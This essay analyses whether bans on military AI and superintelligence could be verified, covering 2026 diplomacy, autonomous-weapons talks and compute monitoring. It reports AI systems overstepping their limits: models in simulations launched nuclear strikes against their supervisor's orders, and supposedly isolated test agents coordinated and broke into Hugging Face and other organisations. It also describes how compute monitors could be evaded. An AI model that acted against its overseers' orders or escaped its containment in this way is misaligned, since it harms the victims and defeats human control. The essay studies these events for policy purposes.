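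Inspectors could not verify a ban on automatic nuclear launch, because no nuclear power would show a rival how its launch orders travel. The case for an unverified ban is still good. The main danger of an automatic system is a launch by mistake, and the violator would suffer from the war that followed. A secret system also would not deter an enemy who did not know about it. Governments therefore have a strong reason to keep the promise whether or not others do, which was never true of germ weapons.

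The weak point is the definition of human control. An officer who has five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may approve it every time. Fujimoto and Benz report simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in a 2024 experiment, including GPT-4, tended to escalate conflicts. In 2025 tests of twelve later models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were games with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how a current system would behave in a real command post. But they suggest that bad advice could be dangerous even when a person makes the final decision, and the 2024 statement does not restrict advice.

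### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so the names of its agreements can mislead. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the talks are the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text.

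On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the plans. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

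Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes much further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

The agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI has no published text, and VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.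 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

The nearest earlier case to the Shenzhen understanding is the 1963 agreement on orbital bombs, which also began as a political promise without inspections. Dean Rusk called it the bottom of a ladder. But that promise was a General Assembly resolution with a public text. The Shenzhen understanding has not reached even that stage, because the two governments have not published any wording they both accept.

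The US-Chinese rivalry over AI has meanwhile intensified. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect the race. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

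### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, are a better test of what states will sign, because governments there had a proposal for a binding treaty to consider. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. Before the parties' review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on such an agreement.

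They did not get their mandate. The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Government experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the working group on the BWC, said that "diplomats are very slow". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

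The Red Cross counted 163 states behind a General Assembly committee resolution in October that called for negotiations on an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block it. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want a freer hand to build such weapons, so their objection is about military value.

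In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, without providing for inspections. Few armed forces wanted such lasers, and armies could still use other lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomous weapons are different because armed forces want them. In September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Activists say that armies have already used drones that can strike targets on their own.

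Even if the major powers changed their minds, verification would still be a serious problem. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, camera and explosive. Investigators examining the wreckage after an attack might not be able to tell whether a person had approved the target. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* points out that a software update can change what a military system does without visibly changing the hardware.

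This also weakens the argument that a few hidden violations do not matter. Wiesner's check on orbital bombs, counting satellites, has no equivalent for drones. A state could openly and legally build 100,000 remotely piloted drones, then make them all autonomous on the first day of a war. Its enemy might be able to do the same, and the threat of retaliation could deter a well-armed state, as the threat of gas deterred some armies in the Second World War, but a country without such a fleet would not have this protection.

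The Red Cross asks for a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The major powers may find that easier to accept, because armies have little use for weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict, and missile defence systems do not need to target people. But armies probably do value autonomous weapons that target people, which this ban would prohibit.

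### Attacks on infrastructure and the break-ins of 2026

A ban on using AI to attack power grids, hospitals or water systems would be a use ban, like the Geneva Protocol. The victim would usually notice the damage but might not know who had caused it, and would find it even harder to show that the attacker had used AI. A simpler rule would ban such attacks whatever the method, which would spare the victim a technical argument like the one over rainmaking under ENMOD.

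Governments already have a rule against some peacetime cyberattacks, though it has no verification or legal force. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack in 2020, and Russia denied responsibility. If charges take five years and a government can deny them, it has little reason to fear breaking the rule.

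States also have reason to prepare such attacks in advance. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. China denied it. A ban on use would not cover such access until the attacker caused damage.

An intrusion in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell who is behind an attack, even in peacetime. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents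 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Hugging Face thus reported the break-in before OpenAI knew its own system was the source, although OpenAI was running the test. The gap may have been longer in another case. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

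These were accidents, and the companies published what they found. A government that had ordered an attack would keep the records to itself, and outsiders would have only the traces on the victim's machines. Those might not show whether a government, a criminal or a runaway program was responsible. A complaint procedure would also be much too slow to stop an attack. ENMOD allows a month just to convene its experts, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

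The incidents are also somewhat encouraging. METR had access to the records and published its findings about six weeks after the attack, while outside scientists lacked such access and needed 13 years to reach Sverdlovsk after the anthrax leak. The planned US–Chinese incident channel could similarly help by letting one government quickly tell the other that an intrusion was an accident. But that government would first have to know about the intrusion, and in July the company itself took until a week after the attack had ended to find out.

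### Superintelligence and the limits of the analogy

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than people at almost all mental work. Many researchers fear that it might escape human control, especially if AI systems had begun to improve themselves. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on her colleagues to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI.

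Of the four proposals, this is the least like the bans that governments accepted without inspections. Supporters of orbital bombs never persuaded most civilian officials that the weapon was worth having. But the American president says of AI that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent says "we must stay ahead". If they are right, a rival that cheated successfully would gain much more than it would have from a hidden missile on the seabed. Under the simple model in the previous section, a ban would then be worth having only if cheating were very unlikely or very easy to detect.

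Retaliation in kind might not help either, because the state that stopped first might not be able to catch up. Daley argues that two rivals may both want warning of each other's progress if neither expects a small lead to last, but that the country in front has no reason to accept even monitoring if its lead could become permanent. Some writers propose sabotage as a substitute. Fujimoto and Benz describe the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would disable any project that threatened to give one state control. Sabotage also depends on detecting the project in time.

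AI also differs from the earlier cases because private companies develop it. President Nixon could end the American germ weapons programme with an announcement because the government owned it. To stop work on superintelligence, a president would need new laws or powers over some of the richest companies in the world. Industry has resisted arms control before, when chemical companies fought the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s and drug companies fought inspections under the BWC. But a drug company could obey the BWC and go on selling medicines, whereas a ban on superintelligence could cover an AI company's next product. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes quickly enough to outpace a slow negotiation.

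Private development makes verification easier in one way, because companies are bad at keeping secrets. Their employees change jobs and talk to reporters, and the companies announce their new models to attract customers. Biopreparat's scientists could not change jobs freely, talk to reporters or publicize their work. The advantage would probably shrink if a government took over AI development and classified it.

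The case against an unverified ban depends on the belief that whoever won an AI race would control what they had built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people. If governments agreed with him, they would see a secret project as a threat to the violator as much as to anyone else. Each would then have its own reason to obey the ban, much as it would with a ban on AI control of nuclear launch. They would still have to agree on where the danger begins, because a system just below that point would be extremely valuable. Current policy in Washington shows little sign that the US government shares Wang's view.

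### What researchers think they could monitor

The most promising thing to monitor is large-scale computing. To train an advanced model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for months. The chips fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that a state has described its declared computing accurately and that it has no large undeclared computing.

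Scher and Thiergart would begin by tracking the chips, because they expect secret data centres to be hard to find. Inspectors could count the chips in each known centre and install cameras to make sure none left. They could do this with existing technology, but would need permission to enter. Future chips might reveal their location by responding to signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away a chip is. A state that extracted the secret key inside a chip could fake the response.

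The next step is to account for how the chips are used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre runs 10,000 chips continuously for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how the centre used 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needs 10 million chip-hours could not fit into that gap, but 28 such centres could together hide one in a month if engineers could split the work between them. If a better training method halved the computing needed, 14 centres would be enough.

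The example shows the two developments that worry Scher and Thiergart most. Distributed training lets many smaller centres work as one, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing a dangerous model requires. Inspectors might respond by limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have enough outside bandwidth to answer users' questions but not enough to join a large training run.

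Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide evidence on its own. The layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using the last three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal or frightened. A determined state could probably get round the first three until researchers have done much more work on them. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most methods in their report need years of development.

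Monitoring large-scale computing would miss a lot of AI development. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller projects. Daley notes that developers can now improve a model's abilities without a new training run, by giving it more computing when it answers questions. A monitor could also confirm how much computing a model used without knowing what the model can do. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell two similar-looking Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to Fujimoto and Benz, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous.

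Monitoring data centres would also do little to verify the other three bans, because the software that guides a drone can run on a small chip inside it, and a nuclear command system doesn't need a giant data centre. Governments would have to rely mostly on spies, insiders and the evidence left after an attack.

Even where monitoring works, the transparency-security trade-off remains. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. The records that prove compliance could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory organises training. Better analysis would help inspectors detect more cheating, but also infer more secrets. The inspected state might then release less data, making the other side more suspicious and leading it to ask for more access. Daley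 therefore expects that better monitoring could sometimes make an agreement harder to reach. He suggests designing each check to reveal only whether the rule has been kept, but admits that nobody has shown this to work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, raised a simpler political doubt: states accepted burdensome inspections for nuclear weapons because they took the danger very seriously, and they gave AI a lower priority. He expected this gap to shrink if AI's risks became more pressing. The incident channel and the Shenzhen talks suggest that AI has since become a higher priority, but they don't suggest that either government would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

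### Ban first, checks later

Most of the technical methods for verifying an AI ban are not ready. Governments could agree on a ban now and add verification later, but the record of the earlier treaties is not encouraging.

| Ban | Checks that came later | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | UN investigations of alleged use, 1987; a new chemical weapons treaty with inspections, 1993 | 62 and 68 years |
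| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A new treaty with a monitoring network and inspections, 1996, not yet in force | 33 years |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None for weapons in orbit | 59 years so far |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | None | 55 years so far |
| BWC, 1972 | Annual declarations, 1986, not legally binding; inspections rejected in 2001 | 14 years for declarations |
| ENMOD, 1977 | None | 49 years so far |

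States never added inspections to any of these treaties. Where inspections did follow, they came through a new treaty decades later, after the Cold War had ended. In 1963 American officials planned to keep open the question of verifying the orbital ban, but in February 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was still proposing a "clear, verifiable agreement" on nuclear weapons in space.

The 1990s were also unusual. Another article from Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in that decade and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Anyone who expects inspections to be added to an AI ban later must also expect a similar change in relations between the major powers.

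An early ban can still help bring about stronger measures later. The Geneva Protocol gave the UN a legal basis for investigating gas attacks, and the BWC obliged its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. But a weak ban may also reduce the pressure for a better one. The partial test ban reduced fallout, and with it the pressure for a full ban, while underground tests continued. A vague promise to keep humans in charge of military AI could have the same effect if it satisfied the public while armies kept automating.

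The work on a comprehensive test ban suggests starting some of the verification work before there is a treaty. An international group of scientists began designing and testing a monitoring system in 1976. The group worked for two decades, and its ideas went into the 1996 treaty. That treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring network is operating and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Daley recommends similar joint trials for AI, in much shorter cycles, with companies and independent scientists testing what a monitoring system can detect and what secrets it reveals. Washington and Beijing could start such trials without agreeing on a ban, and the exchange on testing methods that Bessent described in November would be a natural place to propose them.
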